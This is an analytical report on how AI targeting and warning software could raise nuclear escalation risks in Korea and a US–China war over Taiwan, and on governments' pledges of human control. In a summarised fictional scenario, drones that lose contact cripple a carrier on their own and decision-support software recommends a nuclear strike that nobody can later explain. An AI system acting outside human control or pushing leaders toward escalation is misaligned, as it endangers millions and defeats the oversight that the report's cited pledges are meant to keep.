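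South Korea plans to add dozens of small satellites by about 2030 and cut the gap between passes to roughly 30 minutes, a quarter of its current length. The launcher could then travel only 20 km between passes, which would shrink the search area to a sixteenth, or about 1,250 square kilometres. AI helps because people cannot examine that many images in time. Software can also rule out places without a suitable road or tunnel. North Korea can respond with decoys, or keep its launchers underground until the last moment. It has also fired missiles from a train and from underwater in a lake.

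Reuters reported in June 2018 that the Pentagon had secret projects to use AI to anticipate launches of nuclear-capable missiles and track mobile launchers, and that one pilot project focused on North Korea. Nobody has said publicly how well the pilot worked. Indo-Pacific Command, which includes the American forces in Korea, uses the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sensors and marks possible targets.

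South Korea opened a defence AI centre in 2024 and has tested AI cameras along the border. One reason is a shortage of soldiers. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 in 2025. A false alarm from a border camera wastes a patrol's time, but a similar error about a missile launcher could start a war if Kill Chain leaves only minutes to check it.

A dispute between the allies may have made it harder for South Korea to check its software. *Kim-Trump talks remain possible, top envoy to US says* (Park, 2026) reports that the United States has been limiting the defence intelligence it shares with Seoul, apparently because it suspects that the unification minister, Chung Dong-young, disclosed some of it in public. If the limits cover data on launchers, South Korean analysts have fewer independent sources to test their own software against. The allies' warning would then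 be more like the false-alarm example in which one flawed model causes both alarms.

### A border clash that grows

On 21 September 2026 eighteen South Korean soldiers were clearing a path in the Demilitarised Zone, the strip between the two Koreas, so that the US-led UN Command could inspect suspected North Korean mine-laying. Two mines exploded, seriously injuring two soldiers and slightly injuring a third, according to *Military says NK mine almost certainly caused DMZ blast, vows response* (Bahk, 2026). *DMZ blast exposes heightened dangers along North Korea-South Korea border* (Teo, 2026) reports that South Korean and UN investigators concluded that the North had planted the mines. The North had sent up to 7,000 workers to fortify the border that year, and there had been some 50 crossing incidents, according to *South Korea says border mine blast was caused by North Korea* (AsiaOne,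 2026).

AsiaOne's *South Korea says North Korean mines behind DMZ blast violated armistice* (2026) reports that South Korea's defence minister told parliament the blast violated the armistice and warranted a response. Five weeks after the blast, the unification ministry was still consulting other ministries about what to do, according to Yonhap's *Unification ministry hopes Kim's Dandong trip revives dialogue* (2026). Nothing forced the government to hurry, so it had time to investigate.

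A similar incident escalated further in August 2015. After mines maimed two South Korean soldiers, Seoul resumed propaganda broadcasts across the border, and the two armies exchanged artillery fire before negotiators reached a deal. In 2010 North Korean artillery killed four people on Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary at the time, later wrote that the Americans had thought the South's first plans for retaliation disproportionately aggressive and spent days persuading Seoul to scale them back.

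Drones could leave less time for this. Suppose dozens of North Korean drones cross the border one night and hit a barracks. South Korean software traces their launch site within minutes and recommends destroying it and some nearby artillery. The North moves more rocket launchers into position to fire back. North Korean state media says some of the country's largest launchers can fire nuclear rockets. An analyst sees the launchers moving, the software flags a probable launch, and Seoul destroys them under Kill Chain. Seoul has now destroyed part of Pyongyang's nuclear force while responding only to a conventional attack.

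Past drone incursions were much smaller and did not escalate like this. In December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed the border, and one reached the edge of the no-fly zone around the president's office in Seoul. The South failed to shoot any down and sent its own drones north in response. In October 2024 the North accused the South of dropping leaflets on Pyongyang from drones and threatened retaliation, but did not attack. A special prosecutor later charged Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's president at the time of the flights, alleging that he wanted to provoke the North to create a pretext for martial law.

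A naval clash might be more dangerous. The new constitution doesn't define the sea border. A former deputy head of South Korean intelligence told DW that there are concerns about provocations there after the North deployed more destroyers to the Yellow Sea in May 2026. North Korea has tested cruise missiles from its newest type of destroyer and calls them "strategic", its term for nuclear-capable weapons. A South Korean captain who sank one of these destroyers to protect his own ship might destroy nuclear weapons without knowing it.

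### A strike misread as an attempt to kill Kim

Kim had new reasons in 2026 to fear for his life. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. Babel suggests that the constitutional changes were a response to these events. The timing fits, since North Korea's parliament met in March, but the 2022 law shows that Kim already had this fear.

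In a hypothetical border war, the South is bombing command posts that direct the North's artillery. Targeting software finds a bunker near Pyongyang from its radio traffic and the vehicles that visit it. The bunker also relays orders to missile units. After the South bombs it, a missile commander can't reach Pyongyang because the other lines are jammed. The commander has to guess whether Kim is dead or the radio has failed, and knows that more strikes may be coming. If Kim has delegated launch authority and the unit has nuclear warheads, the commander could launch them.

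The North Korean law sets a lower threshold for a nuclear launch than Perimeter, which reportedly also requires signs of a nuclear explosion. Under the law, any hostile attack that endangers the command system is enough, and conventional bombs or perhaps a cyberattack could endanger it. Analysts warned as early as 2022 that delegating launch authority to lower commanders could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

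AI could contribute to escalation by finding bunkers that the South would once have missed. South Korea deters the North partly by threatening the bunkers from which Kim would command his nuclear forces, so checking targets against a list of nuclear sites would not remove the risk. For the threat to deter Kim safely, he must believe that the South will attack him if he uses nuclear weapons and won't otherwise. If the South struck his command posts pre-emptively, he would no longer believe that holding back protects him.

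Kim's distrust of his own generals may be the best protection, because a dictator who fears a coup has good reason not to delegate nuclear authority. The Institute for the Study of War considers it unclear whether he would delegate in practice. He faces what specialists call the "always/never" dilemma. Weapons should always fire when the leader orders it and never otherwise, but most measures that help with one goal make the other harder. Kim may put off deciding whether to delegate until a war is going badly, when communications are worst and mistakes most likely.

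### A war that involves China or Taiwan

China and North Korea have had a mutual defence treaty since 1961, and Russia signed one with the North in 2024. The United States has about 28,500 troops in South Korea and might want to use some of them in a war over Taiwan. A war in either Korea or Taiwan could therefore spread to the other.

A US–China war could spread to Korea if the United States moved aircraft and Patriot batteries from there to defend its bases in Japan and Guam. Kim might see a chance to seize an island or extract concessions while American forces were occupied. He might also see American bombers arriving for the war with China and fear that they would attack him. South Korea, with fewer interceptors left, would have more reason to destroy North Korean launchers early. All this could happen even if Beijing wanted North Korea to stay out of the war.

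In the second scenario, a Korean war goes badly for the North and allied forces advance towards China, as they did in 1950 before China intervened. American missiles aimed at launchers near the border would fly towards Chinese territory for part of their route. Chinese warning software might classify a few of them as an attack on China, especially if the crisis over Taiwan had already made one seem more likely. Chinese officers would have only minutes to check the warning, but they could wait for the missiles to land, because a handful of conventional warheads could not disarm China.

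This pathway has more steps than the other two and less direct evidence. China also has strong reasons to avoid it, since a nuclear war in Korea could send fallout and refugees across its border. A double crisis is still more likely than if the two wars were independent, because each would move American forces and alarm the same governments.

### Why deterrence may hold

The armistice has lasted since 1953 through incidents much worse than the mine blast of 2026. North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968, and in 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed the North, which denied responsibility. None of these incidents led to full-scale war, because both sides expected it to be ruinous. Kim appears to want mainly to stay in power, and using a nuclear weapon would endanger that more than almost anything else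 he could do.

The record since 1953 puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. If the chance of full-scale war had been 4% every year, there would have been only about a 5% chance of avoiding one for 73 years, so the average yearly risk was probably lower. North Korea has had nuclear weapons only since about 2006, and a 14% yearly risk of nuclear use would still leave a 5% chance of no use in those 20 years. Most of the record also predates AI targeting, solid-fuel missiles and the 2022 law.

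There is little public evidence that North Korea has put AI into its nuclear command system. Its public claims about AI concern torpedoes, missiles, drones and factories. Because the country is so secretive, this is only weak evidence that its nuclear command system doesn't use AI. But its leader wants personal control of every warhead, so he is unlikely to want an automated launch system. North Korea also has few obvious uses for AI in early warning, since it has no known satellites that detect missile launches and so collects far less data than Russia or the United States. For now, the AI systems most likely to affect a North Korean nuclear decision are South Korean and American.

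North Korea has also shown concern about accidents. Before it began new fortification work at the border in October 2024, its army telephoned the American military to prevent a misunderstanding. North Korea had stopped answering South Korea's hotlines in April 2023. A warning can therefore still reach the other side in a crisis, but it may have to go through the American military.

### Diplomacy after the November 2026 inspection

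On 25 November 2026 Kim Jong Un toured two factories for nuclear material, one of them new, and inspected what appeared to be warheads. *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (Hyung-jin Kim and Kim Tong-hyung, 2026) quotes state media as reporting that he called the growth of the arsenal "an irreversible reality" and described low-yield battlefield weapons as crucial and urgent. If North Korea gives such weapons to units near the border, South Korea will be able to strike them from the first hours of a war, and Kim Jong Un will be under more pressure to let local commanders fire them.

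Kim Jong Un's visit to nuclear facilities came days after he ignored Donald Trump's offer to meet during Trump's trip to Asia. Moon Seong Mook, an analyst in Seoul quoted in Associated Press' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026), took the visit as a message that Kim will not discuss giving up his weapons. Panda (2026), in *What Kim Jong Un’s latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, calls it the most significant inspection of warheads since 2023 and says it may hint at the kind of arms control talks Kim would accept. Zwirko (2026), in *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone*, reports that Kim also rejected the idea of seeking "recognition" from other countries. Kim has previously said he could return to talks if Washington dropped its "hostile policy" and respected the North's nuclear status.

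On 1 December Kim met Xi Jinping in Beijing during a state visit. Three days later Trump said he would be meeting Kim "pretty soon", then added "at some point", according to Yonhap's *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just said Trump was willing but "not desperate" to meet. South Korea's ambassador in Washington also thought talks were still possible, though Pyongyang had not responded.

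Hong Ihk-pyo, South Korea's nominee for unification minister, prefers small practical steps to high-level talks with the North, according to Park (2026), in *Unification minister nominee favors small steps over high-level talks with N. Korea*. Reopening the hotlines would be one such step. The two sides could do it without settling whether North Korea may keep its nuclear weapons, and Seoul could then ask directly about a drone or a moving launcher before acting on its software's output.

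## Doctrine and deployed systems in a US–China war over Taiwan

If China invaded Taiwan and the United States defended the island, it would be the first direct war between two states with hundreds of nuclear warheads each. China has about ten times as many warheads as North Korea and would be much harder for the United States to disarm. But American commanders would probably want to destroy missiles and radars on the Chinese mainland, some of which also serve China's nuclear forces. Both countries want to use AI to find targets faster and drones to attack them. Much of the public evidence about China's military AI, however, consists of purchase notices.

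### The nuclear build-up

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, and it could have fired only a minority of them at the American mainland. Its stockpile has more than doubled since, and it has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), warhead production slowed in 2024, but China is still on track to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

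Outsiders can't fully check these numbers. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) can reproduce the American estimate only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. American forecasts have also been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but China still has not reached that number.

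*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China has always sized its nuclear force against its main adversary, whereas some US officials think it wants parity with the United States or a force for coercing its neighbours. In the 1980s the main adversary was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to an ally. After 2011, Chinese leaders began to treat the United States as their main adversary, and they set the size of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16. In Zhang's account, they worried most that an American first strike could destroy most of their missiles and that missile defences could stop the rest.

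This explains the silos well. It explains less fully the nuclear weapons of under 10 kilotons that the Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing, since China does not need small regional weapons to retaliate against American cities. Parity is not a convincing explanation either, because even 1,500 warheads, the highest official American projection for 2035, would be less than half the current US stockpile. The Pentagon has left that projection out of its recent reports.

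If Zhang is right, the United States can influence how far China's build-up goes. Better American software for finding mobile launchers would give China a reason to build more launchers.

### No first use and launch on warning

In a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office repeated the government's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It also promised that China would keep its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security", without saying what that level is.

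The pledge has no published exceptions, but according to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon went further in its 2024 report, judging that Beijing "probably would consider nuclear first use" if a conventional defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. This is an American reading of Chinese intentions, but an American officer choosing targets on the mainland could not safely assume that a conventional strike would never bring a nuclear reply.

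The white paper also lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is improving. The US Department of Defense calls China's aim an "early warning counterstrike", which is close to launch on warning. It cites new satellites and radars, and a test in December 2024 in which China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. It thinks the missiles already in about a third of the new silos also serve this purpose. When reporters asked about the silos, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not address the details and accused Washington of looking for a "pretext" to upgrade its own nuclear forces, according to The Edge Singapore.

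Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. They found no widespread loading of the silos in commercial satellite images, though they may have missed it. They also describe a 2021 exercise in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander skipped the usual evacuation and ordered an immediate launch. This looks like practice for launch on warning, but the Chinese account did not say whether the unit was nuclear. China might only want to be able to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis. Xi Jinping has also removed several Rocket Force commanders in corruption investigations, and US intelligence found that some silo lids did not work properly. Chinese leaders may not want to hand nuclear warheads to that force in peacetime.

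Analysts describe six alert stages for China's nuclear forces, from day-to-day readiness to a formal launch order. As the alert level rises, missile bases speed up their preparations, and designated commanders receive authority to launch once the formal order arrives. In an April 2026 report to other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China said it would raise the alert level when under nuclear threat, partly to deter the enemy. In a war, American analysts who saw lorries taking warheads to missile brigades would have to judge whether China was sending a warning or preparing to fire.

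### Missiles and networks with two jobs

The DF-26 can hit the American base on Guam with a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and some versions can attack ships. China has about 300 DF-26 launchers and, by the Pentagon's count, 550 missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the force has perhaps 100 nuclear warheads, so most DF-26s probably have conventional missions. American radar operators tracking one towards Guam could not tell which kind of warhead it carried.

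That is frightening, but Washington could wait for the impact, because a few missiles aimed at Guam cannot destroy the US nuclear force. American attacks on the launchers may be the more serious problem. If 100 of the 300 launchers had a nuclear role and China had scattered them at random among the rest, an attack on five launchers would have an 87% chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher, and an attack on ten would have a 98% chance.

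China may keep its nuclear and conventional DF-26 missiles apart. If so, American planners could avoid striking most of the nuclear ones, provided they knew where those were. China displayed a specialised conventional version, the DF-26D, in September 2025. But one brigade at Korla in western China reportedly trains for both missions, and some sources have claimed that crews can swap the warhead even after loading the missile onto its vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that every launcher can do this, because the nuclear mission needs special equipment and staff.

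The newer DF-27 missile extends the problem to longer ranges. The Pentagon now lists a conventional version as an intercontinental missile in service, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km (Erickson, 2025). At the upper end, it might just reach Hawaii from the Chinese coast. No country has ever fired a conventional intercontinental missile at a nuclear power. If China fired one at the United States, American warning officers would have to decide whether it carried a nuclear warhead while it was still in the air.

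China's nuclear and conventional command networks are separate at the top, where nuclear orders would probably bypass the joint commanders, but overlap more at lower levels. Each of the Rocket Force's six regional missile bases commands six to eight brigades and has units that store and transport nuclear warheads for them. The United States might bomb a base's headquarters or railway to stop conventional missiles from reaching their launchers, and in doing so cut off nuclear brigades as well.

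Satellites create a similar difficulty for both countries. The US Department of Defense expects China's planned networks of small satellites to support communications, early warning and targeting. Some American satellites carry both nuclear orders and ordinary military messages, and the Pentagon thinks China is probably developing jammers against the radio bands they use. Chinese military texts recommend attacking American information networks early in a war. If China did so to slow American ships, Washington might interpret it as an attack on its NC3.

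### Military AI on both sides

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its vision of future war "intelligentised". Its main operational concept relies on AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American military system and attack them quickly. It is much harder to establish how much of this capability exists.

Sensors are the best-documented part. China has more than 500 satellites that can collect intelligence, and the Pentagon reports that China is investing in and fielding automated detection and tracking from low orbit. At a parade in September 2025, China showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade did not show whether these vehicles can find a target while the enemy is jamming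 them.

The evidence on decision support comes mostly from procurement documents. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA was seeking AI to sharpen sensor data, combine information from different sources and help commanders make decisions. Such requests are good evidence of what military units want, but they don't show that suppliers delivered the systems or that commanders use them.

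Later documents mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download. One is a request for a DeepSeek-based system to control groups of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that PLA researchers imagine using DeepSeek throughout the military command and surveillance network. *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations*, a trade-site article, concludes that parts of the PLA are standardising on these models. That conclusion goes further than the evidence from Reuters, which could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025). None of these documents shows DeepSeek in China's nuclear command system.

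American plans are more public. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, told the Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Thousands of air, surface and underwater drones would attack the invasion fleet and delay it for about a month while other American forces arrived. A Pentagon programme called Replicator was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025, but press reports put the number delivered by then in the hundreds. That summer, Reuters reported a Navy test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it.

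The Pentagon has since announced plans to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones. Most of these have too little range to reach the Taiwan Strait from Guam, which is more than 2,500 km away. They would help Taiwan only if they reached the island, or ships near it, before China cut off access.

| Strength of evidence | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Over 500 intelligence satellites, with some automated tracking by the Pentagon's account | Maven Smart System for targeting; hundreds of Replicator drones |
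| Shown, tested or planned | Autonomous combat aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater drones | Hundreds of thousands of small attack drones; software that lets different drones work together |
| Known only from notices, articles or officials' remarks | AI decision support; DeepSeek control of groups of vehicles | Details of the "hellscape" plan |

Armed forces on both sides therefore already have software that helps find targets. Large swarms that fight together with little human control are still mostly an ambition.

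### When American strikes look like a disarming attack

In a war over Taiwan, China would probably attack American bases in Japan and Guam with conventional missiles. The United States could try to shoot these down, but it would soon run short of interceptors and would want to destroy the launchers. Caitlin Talmadge, in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), warned that such a campaign could wear down China's nuclear forces along with its conventional ones. With the systems now in use, it might go like this:

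1. China fires DF-26s at Guam. American software combines satellite images and radio signals and produces hundreds of possible targets on the mainland.
2. American aircraft and missiles hit launchers, radars and command posts. A few of the launchers belong to units with a nuclear role, and one of the radars also watches for nuclear missiles.
3. The Central Military Commission receives incomplete reports of these losses. It can't tell whether the Americans chose the nuclear targets deliberately, so it raises the alert and sends warheads to more brigades.
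4. American satellites detect the movement. Some advisers in Washington now want to attack the nuclear launchers before they can fire.
5. A damaged Chinese warning network reports more incoming missiles. Xi must decide whether this is another conventional raid or the start of a nuclear first strike.

AI has the largest effect in the first two steps. If an American staff needed a week to prepare such a list, it would have time to ask what else a radar was used for, and Beijing would have time to see where the Americans had stopped. If software finds new targets every hour, the attacks might continue without a pause for either government to explain itself.

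Even so, people would make the most dangerous decisions. The US president could forbid attacks on the mainland, or limit them to the coast, and accept heavier losses at sea and on Guam. The two militaries could also talk, but China has treated such contacts as a reward it can withdraw. In late 2024 the PLA ignored a request from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff for a call.

### When China doubts that it can retaliate

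A war could make China's leaders fear for their nuclear forces even if no American weapon hit a nuclear launcher. They would only have to believe that the United States had learned to find their launchers and submarines.

China bases six nuclear-missile submarines, each with 12 launch tubes, on the island of Hainan, much closer to the fighting than its desert silos. American attack submarines would hunt Chinese submarines to protect aircraft carriers, using software to pick out faint engine sounds from the noise of the sea. A crew might not know whether the submarine it had found carried nuclear missiles. If a Chinese missile submarine then missed a scheduled radio report, Beijing would have to guess whether it had sunk or was staying silent to hide.

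Mobile launchers pose a similar problem. If American missiles destroyed several conventional launchers soon after they left their tunnels, Chinese officers might put this down to luck or an informer, or they might conclude that American AI could now track everything on the roads. Johnson found that Chinese analysts already tend to overestimate American military AI. The Pentagon would have little reason to correct that impression during a war, because it might keep Chinese launchers in their tunnels.

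China would more plausibly respond by dispersing its missiles, attaching their warheads and preparing to launch on warning than by launching everything at once. Each of these steps makes the force harder to destroy and a mistake more dangerous. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war that the tracking software alone would not have caused.

The new silos reduce this fear because attacking them would take so many warheads. If the United States assigned two nuclear warheads to each of the 320 silos, it would need 640, more than a third of those it has deployed, and it would still have to find and destroy China's mobile missiles. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less likely to overreact. But missiles in silos survive a large nuclear attack only if China launches them before the incoming warheads arrive. Relying on silos therefore makes China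 less worried about American tracking but more dependent on its own warning system.

### Defeat and limited nuclear use

A leader might also choose nuclear war deliberately. If the drones in the strait worked as Paparo hopes, China could publicly lose much of its invasion fleet within days, and Xi might fear for his rule and the party's. He could fire a low-yield weapon at Guam, or explode one high above the ocean as a warning. The high-altitude explosion might tempt him because its electromagnetic pulse could disable cheap drones and their radio links, though it would endanger Chinese electronics too.

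But a failed invasion need not threaten the party. China would still have its territory, its army and most of its economy. The government controls the news, so it could declare that it had punished Taiwan and stop fighting, much as it did after a costly war with Vietnam in 1979. Using a nuclear weapon would not replace the ships China had lost, and using one on Taiwan would kill people whom Xi claims as Chinese citizens.

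The United States might be the side facing defeat. If China had sunk two carriers and was landing troops faster than drones could stop them, a US president could consider a nuclear strike on the ports or the invasion fleet. The United States has never pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and it has threatened China with them before. Zhang writes that China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955 because of the nuclear threats it believed it had faced in the Korean War and in earlier crises over Taiwan.

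Either leader would be betting that the other would not respond with a much larger attack. For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese military writings and interviewed Chinese experts. They found that Chinese strategists doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, but were confident that a war with the United States would not become nuclear. American specialists tended to worry more that a conventional war would escalate, but were more hopeful that nuclear use could be kept limited.

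| Question | Common Chinese view | Common American view |
|---|---|---|
| Can a US–China war stay conventional? | Probably, if leaders manage it well | Perhaps, but it could escalate inadvertently |
| Can a nuclear war stay limited? | Probably not | Possibly, so the president should have limited options |
| Who may use nuclear weapons first? | Nobody should, and China has pledged not to | The United States keeps the option |
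| What are low-yield weapons for? | The government has announced no such role | Convincing an enemy that a small nuclear attack would not pay |

These are tendencies, and people within each side disagree. James Mattis, then US defence secretary, told Congress in 2018 that any nuclear weapon used at any time would be a "strategic game-changer", but the Trump administration still put a low-yield warhead on submarine missiles.

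Chinese views may also be changing. The US Department of Defense says the PLA has long wanted to be able to make limited nuclear counterstrikes on military targets and control escalation, and that low-yield weapons would serve this purpose. Cunningham and Fravel had found no clear plans for limited use. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a military can want an option for years before it has the weapons or the doctrine. The department also has a reason to stress the threat when it asks Congress for money, and it has published little of its evidence.

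The older combination of views was also dangerous. Chinese commanders who were confident that a conventional war would stay conventional might take risks that alarmed Washington. An American president might then use one small nuclear weapon to stop them, and Chinese leaders who didn't believe in limited nuclear war might assume that the rest of the American arsenal would follow.

### Johnson's two fictional wars

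Pathways like these depend on how several systems and decisions interact, which is hard to show in a list. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) instead uses two short stories about Taiwan in 2030. The idea of the paradox comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. If two states can destroy each other, neither wants an all-out war, but each may feel freer to start a small one because it expects the other to hold back too. For example, India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

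Scholars disagree about how dangerous small wars are. In what Johnson calls the red-line model, fear of nuclear war reliably limits escalation, so a limited attack carries little nuclear risk. In the brinkmanship model, a small war always carries some risk of escalating out of control, and states exploit that risk to frighten each other into concessions. Johnson favours the second model and borrows an analogy from the political scientist Robert Jervis. If drivers playing chicken had better brakes, they would go faster to be just as intimidating, and the game would be no safer. Better warning software in a nuclear command system might similarly encourage leaders to take greater risks.

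The first story begins at 6.30 one morning, when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel and sinks it. Forged videos and cyberattacks spread, and Chinese nuclear launchers start to move. An American decision-support system recommends a show of force, and the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the strait. A Chinese system classifies the activity as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. China's leaders agree at 7.50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and the exchange that follows kills millions. Human leaders approve the decisive steps, but afterwards nobody can fully reconstruct why the programs gave the advice they did.

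In the second story, China invades Taiwan with piloted fighters and swarms of drones. Some of the drones lose contact with their controllers and cripple an American carrier on their own. The United States intends a limited response and sends a bomber to hit the Hainan naval base with conventional weapons. China interprets this as an attack on its nuclear submarines. It strikes American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii. This ending resembles that of one of the Taiwan wargames.

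The second story is more convincing because it doesn't depend on AI in nuclear command. An American planner could easily regard Hainan as an ordinary naval target and miss the danger unless they thought about the submarines. Fiction can reveal an assumption that a planner didn't know they were making, and show how two reasonable decisions can combine to cause a disaster.

Johnson's stories can't show that the disaster they describe is likely. Johnson says they are meant to illustrate, not predict, but also concludes that they support the brinkmanship model. They can't really support it, because Johnson decided how they would end. A footnote concedes that commanders in the first story might have bought time and prevented the war, and a writer could tell that version just as vividly.

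The first story also assumes that both countries have put AI for strategic decisions into their NC3. As support, Johnson quotes the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review's promise of "advanced" decision support, but the bracketed words "including AI-enhanced" in the quotation are Johnson's addition. The story also departs from Taiwan's regular election schedule by placing a presidential election in early 2030, between the votes due in 2028 and 2032.

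Real incidents have moved more slowly. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone and returned it five days later. These incidents show that the two governments can go more than an hour without responding to a collision, but they don't refute the story, because neither happened during a wider crisis or involved software advising leaders to strike.

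### Why escalation may be less likely than feared

Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control specialist, judged the risk of inadvertent escalation extremely low in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022). Wu argued that China's nuclear forces would survive conventional attacks not aimed at them, and that Beijing would probably keep at least emergency communications with its missile units. China's command system is highly centralised and prioritises preventing unauthorised launches. A field commander who lost contact with Beijing would probably be unable to fire, unlike a North Korean commander, whom Kim might authorise in advance.

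Geography supports this argument. Many of the conventional missiles that threaten Taiwan are near the coast, while the three silo fields are deep inland, out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. China also has tunnels for mobile launchers across large mountain areas. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles. If Chinese leaders share that view, they can lose a radar and several DF-26s without having to make an immediate decision about nuclear weapons.

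The separation is incomplete. One expanding DF-26 brigade is in Anhui province, only about 700 km from Taipei, and the missile submarines are based on the coast. American planners would find it easier to avoid striking the silos than the brigade or the submarines.

China's submarines could provide further reassurance if they could hide. Their newest missile, the JL-3, has a range of about 10,000 km, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. Seattle, the nearest large city in the continental United States, is about 11,000 km from the Hainan base, so a submarine would have to go north or out into the Pacific to threaten it. The submarine would be easier to find there than in waters the Chinese navy protects. Zhang also counts the submarines among the limits of the build-up. For now, China's ability to retaliate depends mainly on its land-based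 missiles.

China's no-first-use pledge helps most early in a war. China has trained and organised its nuclear forces for retaliation for decades, and it has invested heavily in conventional missiles that give it other ways to respond. It keeps most warheads away from their missiles, so leaders would need to take several deliberate steps before they could launch many of them. The pledge protects less well against a false alarm, because a leader who believes that American warheads are on their way would see a launch as retaliation.

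Wu also made this assessment before China had filled many of the new silos. If China attaches warheads to those missiles and trains officers to launch them within minutes, it will lose some of the delay that made accidental war unlikely. It could keep much of that delay by leaving the silo warheads in storage until a crisis and relying on its mobile missiles to survive a surprise attack.

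## Government commitments on AI and nuclear decisions

Outsiders learn about AI in nuclear decisions mainly from what governments choose to declare. Foreign satellites have some chance of spotting the lorries that take warheads to Chinese missile brigades, but they can't see what software a command centre runs. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. None of these statements is a treaty, and they do not all promise the same thing.

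### What the United States, China and Russia have promised

Governments usually phrase these commitments as keeping a human "in the loop". In 2012 the US defence department defined this, for weapons in general, to mean that a person must select each target and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop a machine that is already acting. The "in the loop" definition suits a drone firing at a tank better than a nuclear decision, which passes through many people and machines before anyone selects a target.

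The table compares the main statements, most of them collected in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Date and source | Key words | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Information and launch |
| United States | 2025 defence authorisation act | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Launch |
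| United States | May 2026, report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Information and launch |
| China | November 2024, with the United States | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| China | November 2025, white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons systems, with no mention of nuclear ones in that sentence |
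| Russia | May 2026, report to the NPT conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons generally |

The American pledge goes furthest because it includes "informing" the president. On a strict reading, it would require a person to take part in producing a missile warning. But it sets no minimum for how much that person must check, so an officer who reads a software label and passes it up the chain would meet the requirement.

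Congress's version comes closest to a binding rule because it is in a statute, but it covers only the last step and Congress could repeal it. CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) objected that such commitments are "time and circumstance dependent", but the American commitment has survived the change from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. A 2023 draft of a US declaration on military AI, meant for other states to join, included human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version leaves it out.

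Russia's wording is vague enough to cover Perimeter, because by most accounts a crew makes that system's final decision. In December 2024 Russia also told the United Nations that it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. That objection is legally fair, but it applies equally to Russia's own term, "decisive role".

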